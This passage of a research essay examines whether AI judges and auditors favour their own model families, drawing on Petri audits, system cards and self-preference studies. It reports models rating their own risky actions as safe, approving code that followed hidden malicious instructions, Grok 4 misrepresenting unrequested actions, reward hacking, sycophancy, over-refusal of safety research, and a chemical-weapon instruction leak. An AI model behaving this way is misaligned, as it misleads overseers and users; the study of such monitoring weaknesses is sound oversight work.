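Chen and colleagues ran something closer to an experiment, in which DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in each pair in the same attractive or humorous style. In the attractive style, the DBG score fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3% to 1.4% for Llama-3.1-70B. So wording matters a good deal, but some preference remains when both answers share a style.

After fine-tuning on one shared dataset, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had DBG scores of 2.1% and 1.1%, compared with 6.1% and 7.6% for the developers' own tuned versions, which had different training. The shared training may have removed a difference between the models without making either a better judge. When two judges choose between two answers, a preference they have both acquired gives neither answer an advantage, so it doesn't affect the score. For an audit, shared training could therefore make the problem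 worse.

Predictability may also help explain preference leakage, the bias that Li and colleagues found in judges toward models trained on the judges' output. A model that learned to imitate a judge presumably writes text that the judge can easily predict, even if the two have different brand names. Someone who can't find out how two models were trained could still compute one model's probabilities for the other's text, and Awuni and colleagues recommend treating a large gap as a warning. This only works if the judge's developer makes those probabilities available, and Chen and colleagues couldn't get them for the three commercial models they tried.

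*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar bias in models that judge image captions. The researchers had 12 models caption 4,500 images and score one another's captions. After adjusting for how generous each judge was and how well each model's captions scored overall, they found that all 12 favoured their own. Some related models also favoured one another, which the researchers tentatively attributed to reused components and overlapping training data.

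### Newer models and whole conversations

Most of these judges are old by now, but *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that practising doctors had submitted to a clinical search service, then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst, with the models' names hidden and the order shuffled.

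On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Qwen models' answers nearly always came near the bottom, so a count of how often they ranked themselves first would not have shown their bias.

Hiding which model wrote each answer did not reduce the bias. When the researchers labelled every answer with its author on 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that judges could favour their student models' answers without being able to identify them. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference, and the bias was 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions.

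Judges also ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes models judging their own answers, so it doesn't isolate the preference for a sibling, meaning the other model in the family. But if models had no preference for a sibling's answer, averaging those rankings with the ones they gave their own answers would have cut the figure to about 0.6. It stayed at 1.27, which suggests that models favour a sibling's answer nearly as much as their own.

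The same study also tested whole conversations, which is unusual. The eight models played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, with a Mistral model as the patient, and then ranked one another's transcripts. The bias was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, and didn't clearly depend on the length of the conversation. So family or self-preference persists when the judge reads a transcript, although these judges were rating clinical skill and still compared eight candidates side by side.

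Ranks make the bias look larger than it would on an audit's scale, because a small difference in score can move an answer a whole place when several answers are close in quality. The judges also scored each answer from 0 to 5, but the scores from single judges are hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did but scored them 0.75 points lower, probably because it marks severely in general. Averaging over all eight judges cancels out differences in severity, and the average bonus for a judge's own answer is only 0.17 points out of 5.

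The judges may still have been right. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, and a judge may rank answers that match its own medical opinions highly because those opinions are sound.

### Judging harm

Auditors look for misconduct, but most of the studies above avoided examples of it. Spiliopoulou and colleagues deliberately left out prompts that might call for harmful content. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, says a model has a conflict of interest when it judges the safety of its close relatives, but bases this on principle rather than new measurements.

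*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models respond to risks to children, provides the most relevant data. Its 500 prompts include requests for help in winning a child's trust under false pretences and messages from lonely teenagers who have grown dependent on a chatbot. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judged the replies, including their own, on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5.

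The researchers calculated each model's failure rate under each judge to see whether judges were easier on their own families. They saw no strong pattern of favouritism, and the models compared in much the same way under every judge except Gemini, which agreed least with human raters. Opus's judgments make up 70% of the official score, although Opus is also one of the models being tested. It still had relatively few failures when the researchers removed it from the judging panel.

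This result is some evidence that judges don't go much easier on themselves when assessing whether a reply is harmful. But variation between repeated runs could hide a slight leniency. Each judge's "family" consisted only of the judge itself, so the comparison measures only self-preference, not leniency towards other models in the family. The test also differs from an audit because the judges read replies to prepared prompts rather than long conversations in which a model might conceal what it was doing.

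*MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of chatbots acting as mental-health counsellors, also reports no family pattern. Its original judge was GPT-4o-mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite then reclassified every reply as harmful or not, and the two judges agreed on 60.3% of GPT-3.5's replies and 61.9% of Gemini 2.5's. These figures would count against self-preference only if it raised agreement about OpenAI's models, and it need not. Agreement would fall if GPT-4o-mini labelled GPT-3.5's harmful replies harmless and Gemini didn't, and it might fall equally for both counsellors if each judge favoured its own family in this way. To detect self-preference, we would need to know which judge called a reply harmful when the other did not, and an agreement rate doesn't show that. The two judges also hardly shared a standard of harm, since their agreement on most of the other counsellors was close to 50%.

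The main result on the actions of AI agents comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), which tested models that monitor themselves. Ten models rated the risk or correctness of actions such as changing code or forwarding an email. The same action appeared either in a fresh conversation, as something the user had submitted, or in the model's own earlier turn, with the request for a rating as a follow-up. Its quality and style therefore could not explain a difference in the rating.

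The models often rated an action as safer when it appeared as their own. In a simulation involving confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation but 0 when asked as a follow-up. In one coding test, models were five times as likely to approve a change that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code when the change appeared as their own. They also became worse at telling working code from broken code. In a fresh conversation, they rated a working piece of code higher than a broken one 99% of the time, but this fell to 89% when the model wrote the code and rated it in the same turn.

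Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, which matches the medical result on names. The bias was much weaker, and often absent, when another model had produced the action. The bias is therefore probably not a family preference, and an audit avoids most of it by giving the judge a finished transcript in a new conversation. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4 looked like an almost perfect monitor in every format when tested on other models' actions, and its weakness appeared only when it was tested on its own. By the same reasoning, auditors have to test a Claude judge on Claude's misconduct to learn how well it catches it.

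### From preferring an answer to excusing a fault

A slight preference can change which of two good answers a judge picks, but it takes a much larger one to change what happens after a judge scores a single transcript for deception. The average bonus in the medical study was 0.17 points out of 5, which would be worth about 0.3 points on Petri's scale of 1 to 10 if it carried over in proportion. A lie that deserved an 8 would then get a 7.7 and still rank near the top of the transcripts that people read.

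The harm would be greater in borderline cases. The cutoff in *CAREBench* is 1.7, so a single judge that gives a reply 1 rather than 2 turns a failure into a pass. People would also be least likely to notice subtle faults without the judge's help.

What the judge has to decide also matters. "Which answer is better?" leaves room for taste, whereas "Did the model claim to have run a test that it didn't run?" can be checked against the transcript. Specific questions should therefore reduce the bias, but the evidence so far is disappointing. Besides their own result on scoring criteria, Ansari and colleagues cite research by Pombal and colleagues (2026) in which self-preference persisted even with supposedly objective yes-or-no criteria. However, those criteria described good answers, and a judge that is a little too ready to agree that an answer is complete won't necessarily overlook a lie.

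If judges favour their own family because its prose is familiar, the bias might fade when it would do the most damage. Suppose a target starts to deceive its users in a way that a closely related judge never would. The judge should find the deceptive passages harder to predict, so the target would lose some of the advantage of familiar prose. If the judge has the same fault, it would expect such passages, and the target would keep that advantage. A related judge would therefore be most lenient toward the faults it shares, though the studies above do not test this reasoning.

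An average family preference would be a poor measure of that danger. A model family might have 20 known faults, of which its judge shares only one. If the judge's miss rate is 60 percentage points higher than an outside judge's on that fault and the same on the other 19, the average difference is 60 / 20 = 3 points, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in most of these studies. A general preference for its family's prose could produce the same 3 points by making the judge slightly less accurate on every fault. Telling these two cases apart requires comparing the judges' miss rates on each fault.

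## Five models audit and judge fourteen targets in Petri

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a commercial model, so researchers can't calculate how many an auditor misses. But they can compare the scores that different auditors and judges give the same targets. The pilot that Anthropic ran when it released Petri in October 2025 is the closest thing to a crossed comparison in real alignment audits.

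The pilot had 14 targets and 111 seed instructions. Five models served as both auditor and judge: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini. That makes 25 pairings of auditor and judge. Each auditor ran every seed once on each target, which produced 5 × 111 = 555 transcripts per target. Every judge then scored every transcript, for 5 × 555 = 2,775 scores per target. Anthropic used five models to limit the influence of any single model's biases.

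All five judges read the same transcripts, so differences in the conversations can't explain why one judge scored a target lower than another. The auditors are harder to compare because each held its own conversations, only 111 per target, and some of the difference between two auditors comes from how those conversations went by chance.

The published results are averages over all 25 pairings, which reduces a family bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose every judge scored targets from its own family 0.10 too low on Petri's reporting scale of 0 to 1. Claude and OpenAI targets each had two related judges out of five, so their averages would be 0.04 too low. Gemini targets had one, so their averages would be 0.02 too low. Grok-4 and Kimi K2 had no related judges, so their averages would be unaffected.

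A bias of that size wouldn't erase the large differences between targets. On "misaligned behavior", a score covering anything concerning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 averaged about 0.15, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and two others averaged 0.42 to 0.44. But Anthropic also ranked Sonnet 4.5 ahead of GPT-5 "by a slight margin" in its announcement, and a small bias could reverse that order if it were stronger in one developer's judges than in the other's.

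### How the judges differed

Anthropic measured how similarly each pair of judges ranked the transcripts for misaligned behaviour. The two Claude judges agreed most. Gemini was between the Claude and OpenAI judges, and its rankings correlated reasonably well with both.

In preliminary tests, when one judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. This inconsistency limits how well two different judges can agree. If each judge has a repeat correlation of 0.80, two judges with identical standards would correlate at only about 0.80, and a pair whose scores correlate at 0.60 would have underlying standards that correlate at about 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

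Anthropic sees some benefit in this variation for exploratory work because it makes a judge less likely to underrate a whole group of similar transcripts. That is true of borderline cases, but if a judge rates a fault as trivial, its scores for that fault will vary only between perhaps 1 and 2, and none of those transcripts will rank near the top of the list that people read.

The agreement between the Claude judges could mean that they make the same mistakes, but two accurate judges would also agree. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on accuracy. It presents a companion tool that measures how often a target shows one specified behaviour. The researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of many judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75, and these two agreed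 with each other more than any other pair did. If the human scores were perfect and the two models' errors were independent, the correlation between the models would be about 0.86 × 0.75 = 0.65. A much higher figure would suggest shared errors, though it could also mean that both models noticed something the human scorers missed.

Gupta and colleagues also attribute the Claude models' good results to the prompts, which the team had refined by studying those models' mistakes. Anthropic similarly optimised Petri's judge prompt for Opus 4.1, so the Claude judges may agree partly because the instructions suit them both.

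One of the OpenAI judges, o4-mini, consistently scored transcripts as less misaligned than the other judges did, and it tended to give either a 1 or a 10. Anthropic advises against using it as the only judge. A crossed comparison would subtract this general leniency, which isn't a preference for its own family. But the leniency could hide such a preference, because a judge that already gives most transcripts a 1 can't score its own family's transcripts any lower.

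GPT-5 is the only judge that seems to favor its own developer's models. It rated GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as less misaligned than the other judges did, and its ratings of the remaining targets were closer to theirs. Random variation is unlikely to explain this. Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-5's scores change much more between repeat readings than the Claude models' scores do, but random changes largely cancel out over 555 transcripts.

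### What the "slight evidence" supports

Anthropic sums up the pilot as "some slight evidence" that some judges are biased towards their own family. Its analysis names only GPT-5 as showing potential bias and presents no formal test. GPT-5's average scores are fairly precise because of the number of transcripts, but one judge's scores are weak grounds for a claim about judges in general. Anthropic does not report that its own two judges favoured Claude.

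The pattern may also not be favouritism. GPT-5 could be lenient about mild misconduct and strict about severe misconduct, whatever the target. It would then differ most from the other judges on well-behaved targets, whose faults are mostly mild, and two of the three targets it seemed to favour, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, were among the best behaved. Its scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could test this explanation, because that model's average was about as low as theirs. If GPT-5 were merely lenient about mild faults, it should have underrated Sonnet 4.5's misconduct by about as much.

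The judges may also have different values. Model families differ in which faults they have. In Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing, for example, models acting as company agents came across apparent wrongdoing, and Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest whistleblowing score, about 0.8, while GPT-5 had the lowest, about 0.25. Suppose OpenAI's models are marked down mostly for some other fault, such as obeying a company's dubious instructions too readily, and GPT-5 rates that fault as minor. It would then judge OpenAI's models leniently without being partial to them. Researchers could test this by finding the same obedience in transcripts from Claude or Grok. If GPT-5 also rated it as minor there, its standards would be the cause of the leniency.

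The prompt could have a similar effect, because instructions that correct Opus 4.1's misreadings may leave GPT-5's in place. If GPT-5 misreads all transcripts in the same way, the error cancels out when we compare families. But misreading a behaviour that is more common in OpenAI's models would look like family preference.

Human scores for a sample of the transcripts would help to separate these explanations by showing whether GPT-5's scores for OpenAI's models were too low or the other judges' scores were too high. Spiliopoulou and colleagues had human scores for the answers in their study, but Anthropic reports none for the pilot.

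Even a clear result could reveal only faults on which the judges differ. If a transcript contains a subtle lie and all five judges give it a 1, their scores don't differ, just as they wouldn't for a harmless conversation. This could happen fairly often, because the five judges came from only three developers, and capable models from different developers share many of their errors on exams. The comparison would also miss faults that appear only in situations none of the five auditors creates. In its announcement, Anthropic accepted that using current AI systems as auditors places "some fundamental limits" on the tests.

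### How the auditors differed

GPT-5 seemed better than the other auditors at auditing Claude Sonnet models, as we would expect if the Claude auditors had a blind spot for Claude's faults. But Anthropic doesn't report that o4-mini and Gemini, which are also from outside the Claude family, did better than the Claude auditors. Nor does it report that GPT-5 had the same advantage on Claude Opus models, where a blind spot common to the family should also appear.

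An auditor that produces higher scores isn't necessarily better either, because it could be pushier rather than more perceptive. While developing Petri, Anthropic found that some auditors pushed the target into behaviour that is only of interest when it arises without pressure. Others gave up after one refusal.

Gemini had more basic problems. It acted as though it were the target in about 10% of transcripts and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30%. Anthropic changed the auditor prompt and limited Gemini to one tool call per turn, which helped but didn't make it reliable. Gemini was also the only auditor from Google, so the pilot offers little evidence on how well Google's models audit one another.

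The auditors' ranking also depended on their instructions. With an earlier version of the auditor's system prompt, o4-mini brought out much more misaligned behaviour than the other auditors. That advantage didn't last, and Anthropic concluded that it was hard to call any one auditor better than the rest. So GPT-5's advantage with the Sonnet models might also disappear if the prompt were reworded again.

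In another experiment with Claude targets, Gupta and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They used system prompts to give Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 unusual traits, had Opus 4.1 write the test scenarios, and had four models conduct the conversations. Opus 4.1 was best at telling the altered models from the unaltered ones. GPT-5 barely brought out one trait, a tendency to become more upbeat as a conversation continued. The altered model scored about one point higher than the unaltered one when GPT-5 ran the conversations, compared with about six points for the other auditors.

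This doesn't show that a related auditor is better. Opus 4.1 also wrote the scenarios and judged the results, so the test may have favoured its style of conversation. The traits came from a system prompt, so there is no reason to think Opus 4.1 shared them. Gupta and colleagues' impression is that Opus 4.1 is the strongest at drawing out behaviour in conversation, while GPT-5 is better at simulating technical settings such as a coding project. One auditor's advantage over another may therefore depend on the kind of scenario as well as the target.

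### Petri 2.0

In January 2026, Anthropic published new results with a smaller panel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were the auditors, and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were the judges. The two auditors each used 181 seed instructions, producing 362 transcripts per target, and the three judges each scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per target. Anthropic published only averages over the auditors and judges, and reported no family effects in either direction.

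A Claude auditor and a GPT auditor each tested both Claude and GPT targets, so anyone with the separate scores could make a crossed comparison as a partial check. The result would still be ambiguous, because each developer supplied only one auditor and one judge. The pilot had two OpenAI judges, GPT-5 and o4-mini, and the contrast between them shows how much two models from one developer can differ. With only GPT-5.1 on the panel, the comparison couldn't distinguish a trait shared by OpenAI's models from a peculiarity of GPT-5.1.

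The new panel treats the three largest developers more evenly, but models from other developers remain at a disadvantage. If each judge scored its own family 0.10 too low, the averages for Claude, GPT and Gemini targets would all be about 0.03 too low, while Grok 4's would be correct. Anthropic singled out Grok 4 for its high rate of deceiving users, but that finding doesn't rest on the scores alone. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that Grok 4 repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned.

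Anthropic also rewrote many of the seeds for this version, adding background and constraints because auditors had filled gaps in vague instructions with unrealistic details. The added detail leaves less room for the auditor's own habits, but it makes the audit depend more on the faults that people thought to look for.

### Swapping Gemma and Claude

Auditors and judges can differ a good deal even when neither is related to the target, and an August 2026 experiment gives some idea of how much. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) extended Bloom to find rare behaviour more efficiently. One of its tests split the auditor's work between a generator, which wrote the scenarios and the user's messages, and a judge. Either Google's Gemma-4-26B or Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled each role. The target was Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that the method steered towards encouraging self-harm. The judge rated how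 strongly each of 100 transcripts showed this behaviour, and the researchers converted the average to a percentage.

| Generator | Judge | Behaviour score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Gemma | 99.5% |
| Gemma | Claude | 96.0% |
| Claude | Gemma | 97.7% |
| Claude | Claude | 89.6% |

Skapars and Manino call the two models interchangeable for their purposes. The judges' agreement was 0.95 on Gemma's transcripts and 0.90 on Claude's, on a measure that gives more weight to larger disagreements and where 1 is perfect. Still, the all-Gemma and all-Claude versions differ by almost ten points. Kinship can't explain that gap, because neither model comes from the target's family. In an audit of a Gemma or Claude target, though, a gap of that size might be mistaken for an effect of kinship.

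Claude seems harsher on its own transcripts than on Gemma's if we compare point differences, but not if we compare ratios. Replacing Gemma with Claude as judge lowered the score by 3.5 points on Gemma's transcripts and by 8.1 on Claude's. But the scores are close to 100%, and the shortfall from 100% grew eightfold on Gemma's transcripts (from 0.5 to 4.0 points) and less than fivefold on Claude's (from 2.3 to 10.4). Pilot results for the best-behaved targets could have the same problem, because their scores are near the bottom of the scale.

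The researchers also had Claude rescore transcripts that Gemma had already judged from the study's other search methods. For two of the methods, Gemma's scores had played no part in the search or in choosing which transcripts to keep. The judges' averages for these were nearly the same, at 31.7% and 33.4% for one method and 33.5% and 33.4% for the other. For the remaining methods, where Gemma's scores had guided the search or the selection, Claude's averages were 3.5 to 19.8 points lower. One would expect this even if the judges were equally good, because choosing the transcripts with the highest scores also selects those that the first judge happened to overrate, and a second judge won't usually make the same errors.

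People who read the worst transcripts from a Petri audit rely on the same kind of selection. A second judge can identify transcripts that don't belong in that group, but it has to read the ones the first judge passed over to find a fault that the first judge scored too low.

### Grok auditing Grok

The most suggestive figures about auditors come from *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether extra material, such as a real codebase, makes a Petri auditor more effective. The study was not designed to measure a family effect. Its auditors were GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and its targets were Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, all in coding tasks. The scores were averaged across three judges from other model families, so that family ties between judges and the models they scored would not affect the comparison.

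In the sycophancy test, the auditor tried to make the target approve a code change with a real defect. In the reward hacking test, it looked for cases where the target made a project's checks pass without doing the work. With no extra material and 20 conversations per pairing, the average scores on a 1-to-10 scale were as follows.

| Auditor | Sycophancy in Grok | Sycophancy in DeepSeek | Reward hacking in Grok | Reward hacking in DeepSeek |
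|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.35 | 5.70 | 1.70 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.5 | 2.35 | 7.40 | 4.78 | 3.85 |

Grok brought out more sycophancy than GPT-5.6 did when the target was DeepSeek, but less when the target was Grok. The two subtractions of a crossed comparison give

(3.35 − 2.35) − (5.70 − 7.40) = 1.00 + 1.70 = 2.70 points.

A positive result means that Grok found less in itself than its performance on DeepSeek would lead us to expect. For reward hacking the same calculation gives

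(1.70 − 4.78) − (1.68 − 3.85) = −3.08 + 2.17 = −0.91 points,

so Grok found slightly more in itself than expected.

The published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.9 points for each result. The sycophancy figure is therefore three standard errors from zero, while the reward-hacking figure could easily be chance. The sycophancy pattern also appeared in the other two versions of the experiment, at 4.60 points when the auditors had a codebase to draw on and 2.81 points when they had transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour.

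This is better evidence of an auditor with a family blind spot than anything in the Petri pilot's account of its auditors, but it has obvious weaknesses. Slater and colleagues didn't set out to test for a family effect, and only one pairing has an auditor and a target from the same family. GPT-5.6 may just be good at putting pressure on Grok. Shared training could also explain the result without any blindness to sycophancy. The auditor has to invent the defect in the code, and Grok may tend to invent defects that Grok, as the target, can easily recognise. A target that is sure of the defect has less reason to give way. GPT-5.6 might invent defects that Grok is less sure of.

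The auditor's instructions again had a large effect. When GPT-5.6 received transcripts of Grok's earlier behaviour and the abstract of a paper on reward hacking, Grok's reward-hacking score rose from 1.70 to 6.12. Across the four pairings, the abstract alone produced most of the increase. The transcripts and abstract no longer made a difference when the test was repeated with another team's description of reward hacking. A single paragraph of instructions can change a score by more than the 2.70 points that kinship might explain, so a test for family effects would need to repeat the comparison with several sets of instructions.

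## Claude models auditing Claude models before release

Before releasing a Claude model, Anthropic runs a private audit of it that resembles Petri but has many more scenarios. Other Claude models, and sometimes the target itself, act as auditor and judge. Anthropic publishes the results in a system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, and uses them as part of its case that the model is safe to deploy. If auditors miss the faults they share with a target, the consequences would be most serious in these audits.

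### Which models did the auditing

The table gives Anthropic's choices for three models in 2026. A "helpful-only" model is a version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

| Target | Auditor | Judge | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Opus 4.5, helpful-only | Opus 4.5, helpful-only | An earlier model is less likely to grade its own output favourably |
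| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Opus 4.6, helpful-only, for half the sessions; Mythos Preview for the rest | The same model as the auditor | Mythos Preview was a far more effective auditor than earlier models |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Opus 4.7, helpful-only, and Mythos Preview | The same two models | None reported |

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran about 2,400 investigations, three for each of about 770 seed instructions. Anthropic writes in the Mythos Preview card that it had until then always used a previous frontier model with reduced guardrails as the auditor. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical reading on the forum LessWrong, puts the number of sessions for Opus 4.8 at about 2,600.

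An earlier Claude model auditing a new one can't favour itself, but it may have had much the same training as the target. Li and colleagues found that preference leakage was weaker, but still present, when the judge was a relative of the teacher model rather than the teacher itself. Using the previous Claude model as the auditor might likewise reduce family preference without removing it.

Anthropic has continued to use the audit on its later models. In July, it called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date by this measure. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, reported slightly more misaligned behaviour than in Opus 5. So the audit doesn't always rate the newest model as the most aligned. The card also has a section on the audit's potential blind spots.

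Other developers publish less about their tests. In *GPT 5.5*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" beside Anthropic's. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review of an earlier Claude card, he complained that Google's overview of its Gemini 3 Pro tests often mentioned a test but withheld the result. He made a milder version of the same complaint about Anthropic. Neither remark is about auditors, so neither shows whether OpenAI and Google name the models that audit theirs.

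### Mythos Preview as its own auditor

Anthropic found that Mythos Preview drew out surprising and worrying behaviour more effectively than earlier models did, and in more realistic scenarios. Anthropic therefore audited every target twice with the same set of about 1,150 seeds, once with helpful-only Opus 4.6 as auditor and judge and once with Mythos Preview in both roles. Each target went through about 2,300 investigations.

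Changing the auditor changed the particular findings but not the overall trends in the scores, and Anthropic saw no indication that either model favoured itself. Anthropic also reports no metric on which Mythos Preview did significantly worse than an earlier model under one auditor and significantly better under the other.

A biased judge could easily pass that last test. Suppose Opus 4.6 deserves a score of 2.0 for misaligned behaviour and Mythos Preview deserves 1.4, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Suppose each model takes 0.2 off its own score.

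| Auditor and judge | Score for Opus 4.6 | Score for Mythos Preview | Lead of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Mythos Preview | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Average | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

Both audits rank Mythos Preview ahead of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 would have to lower its own score by more than 0.6 to reverse that order, and even then the reversal might not be statistically significant. The test was especially easy to pass because Mythos Preview improved on nearly every safety metric, often by a lot.

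A crossed comparison would reveal the bias, because the leads found by the two audits differ by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, the sum of the two discounts. Anthropic has the separate scores, and its broader statement about self-favouring may rest on a similar comparison. But its charts show only the average of the two audits, so outsiders can't make the comparison themselves. In the example, averaging restores the correct lead of 0.6, but both models still look 0.1 better than they should compared with a third model, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, that never judged itself.

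On some metrics, the models also showed very little misbehaviour for a judge to excuse. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of the card, estimates from the charts that Mythos Preview averaged about 1.05 for cooperation with misuse and 1.03 for going along with instructions to deceive users. Scores cannot go below 1, so an average of about 1.05 across the two audits means that neither score was above about 1.10. Favouritism could have had a larger effect on ratings of good qualities, such as "good for the user", where the models scored between about 7.1 and 7.9.

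Another weakness of the comparison is that the auditor and judge changed together. Mythos Preview might be good at finding its own weak points and draw out misbehaviour that adds 0.2 to its score, then take 0.2 off when it judges the transcripts. The score would be the same with a less perceptive auditor and an impartial judge. Having each model judge the other's transcripts as well would separate the two effects.

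Like any crossed comparison, this one would still miss a fault that both models share and neither recognises. Anthropic's two audits give evidence on whether a Claude model favours itself over other Claude models, but leave open whether Claude models share a blind spot.

One of the audit's findings suggests how a bias towards Claude models in general might arise. When Anthropic looked for self-serving behaviour in Mythos Preview, it found hardly any loyalty to that particular model, but it did find an occasional reluctance to disparage Anthropic or act against the company's interests. Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants the model to have, strongly associates the Claude name with admirable traits, and the reluctance may be an unintended effect of this. Anthropic calls the tendency weak and thinks it unlikely to produce deception or badly biased reasoning. But if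 it did affect judging, it would presumably help every Claude target, and replacing one Claude judge with another wouldn't expose it.

### Changing only the author's name

Anthropic has also tested more directly whether its judges score Claude too leniently. For the Opus 4.6 card, it collected transcripts of AI agents at work, some of which contained unacceptable actions such as misleading the user or escalating the agent's own permissions. Claude models scored each transcript for safe behaviour from 0 to 10. A model outside the test had written all the transcripts, but the prompt attributed each one either to Claude or to another frontier model. Anthropic measured self-preference as the average score under the Claude label minus the average under the other label.

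Anthropic ran four versions of the test, varying whether the judge was reminded that it was Claude and whether it wrote out its reasoning before giving a score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were measurably more lenient when they believed that Claude had written the transcript, especially after the reminder. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points.

In the later card, Anthropic reports that the difference for an earlier version of Mythos Preview was less than 0.1 points and not significantly different from zero. *Section 4b*, another part of the online summary, puts the released version below 0.2 and Sonnet 4.6 between the Opus models and Haiku 4.5.

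This test is closer to an audit than most studies of self-preference, because the judges scored an agent's conduct, some of which was bad. Only the label changed, so differences in quality can't explain the result. A bonus of 0.2 points wouldn't hide a serious fault.

However, the label is probably the least important part of the problem, since the judges that Ansari and colleagues tested favoured their own answers without it. Familiar text may matter more, but Anthropic's test doesn't cover that, because no model in the test wrote any of the transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that the test doesn't measure whether a judge can recognise its own work without being told.

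The test would also miss a flawed standard that the judge shares with the agent. If the judge gives an agent 8 out of 10 for safety when it deserves 3, and does so under both labels, its measured self-preference is zero.

The result for Opus 4.5 is reassuring about the audit of Opus 4.6, but the judge in that audit was a slightly different model, the helpful-only version of Opus 4.5. Training a model not to refuse could plausibly change how severely it judges harm, and a test that compares two labels wouldn't detect a change that applied to both.

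### Reasons to use a Claude auditor

The most practical argument for a related auditor is that Anthropic can remove the training that leads its own models to refuse auditing work, but can't do the same to a competitor's. An auditor has to play fraudsters and would-be bomb makers, and ordinary models are trained to avoid helping such people. They can also mistake safety research for misuse. Anthropic found that its Claude 4.5 models refused about 60% of a set of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research, and Opus 4.6 refused 14%. In one case, Opus 4.6 declined to write software that would make test prompts look like real use, which is close to an auditor's regular work.

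Removing that training also makes the auditor a little less like the target, which may reduce the risk of a shared blind spot. How much it helps depends on where the fault comes from. A habit of deferring to experts, for example, seems more likely to come from the training that makes a model agreeable and useful, which a helpful-only model keeps.

Using Claude models as auditors also has an obvious confidentiality benefit, though Anthropic doesn't give this as a reason for choosing them. By April, the auditor could give the target a real computer environment to work in, and Anthropic sometimes filled it with copies of its internal code and sessions from its own users. An auditor from another company would ordinarily have to receive some of this material. Anthropic also withholds many of its scenarios from the public, because future models might learn them in training and then recognise the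 test.

Models from other companies can evidently take part in audits before release, though, if the scenarios are public and the tools are simulated. The same card includes a comparison made with the public Petri 2.0, in which GPT-5.4 was one of the auditors, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the judges, and an early version of Mythos Preview was one of the targets.

Anthropic said it let Mythos Preview audit itself because of the model's capability. A weak auditor from another family may share no blind spots with the target and still find fewer faults, because its scenarios are clumsy or it stops too soon. The card describes Mythos Preview's advantage but gives no measurement of it, so readers can't weigh it against the risk of bias.

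Some of that advantage may come from Mythos Preview's insight into its own weaknesses, as the research on models predicting their own behaviour would suggest. If so, Mythos Preview should beat Opus 4.6 as an auditor by more when the target is Mythos Preview than when it is an older Claude model. A difference in general ability would give Mythos Preview an advantage on both targets.

The audits have found faults that two Claude models share. While testing Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran a small pilot in which the auditor could set up a computer with a word processor and a spreadsheet program. In one session, Opus 4.6 put detailed instructions for making mustard gas into a spreadsheet. Some kinds of misuse seen in the pilot had been absent or much rarer in text conversations. Opus 4.5 gave similar results in the same environment, so the weakness wasn't new. Earlier tests had missed it because they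 were run in a different setting. However, this fault is easy for a judge to recognize, since a rubric can state plainly that a model must not help anyone make chemical weapons.

Another experiment tested what auditors do when people don't choose the scenarios. In each round, twenty auditor agents investigated Opus 4.6, and a model then read all their findings and proposed twenty new directions. After about fifty rounds, the system had clarified several weaknesses. For example, Opus 4.6 reliably refused direct requests for help making controlled drugs but sometimes complied when the request used molecular formulas or looked like an advanced exam question.

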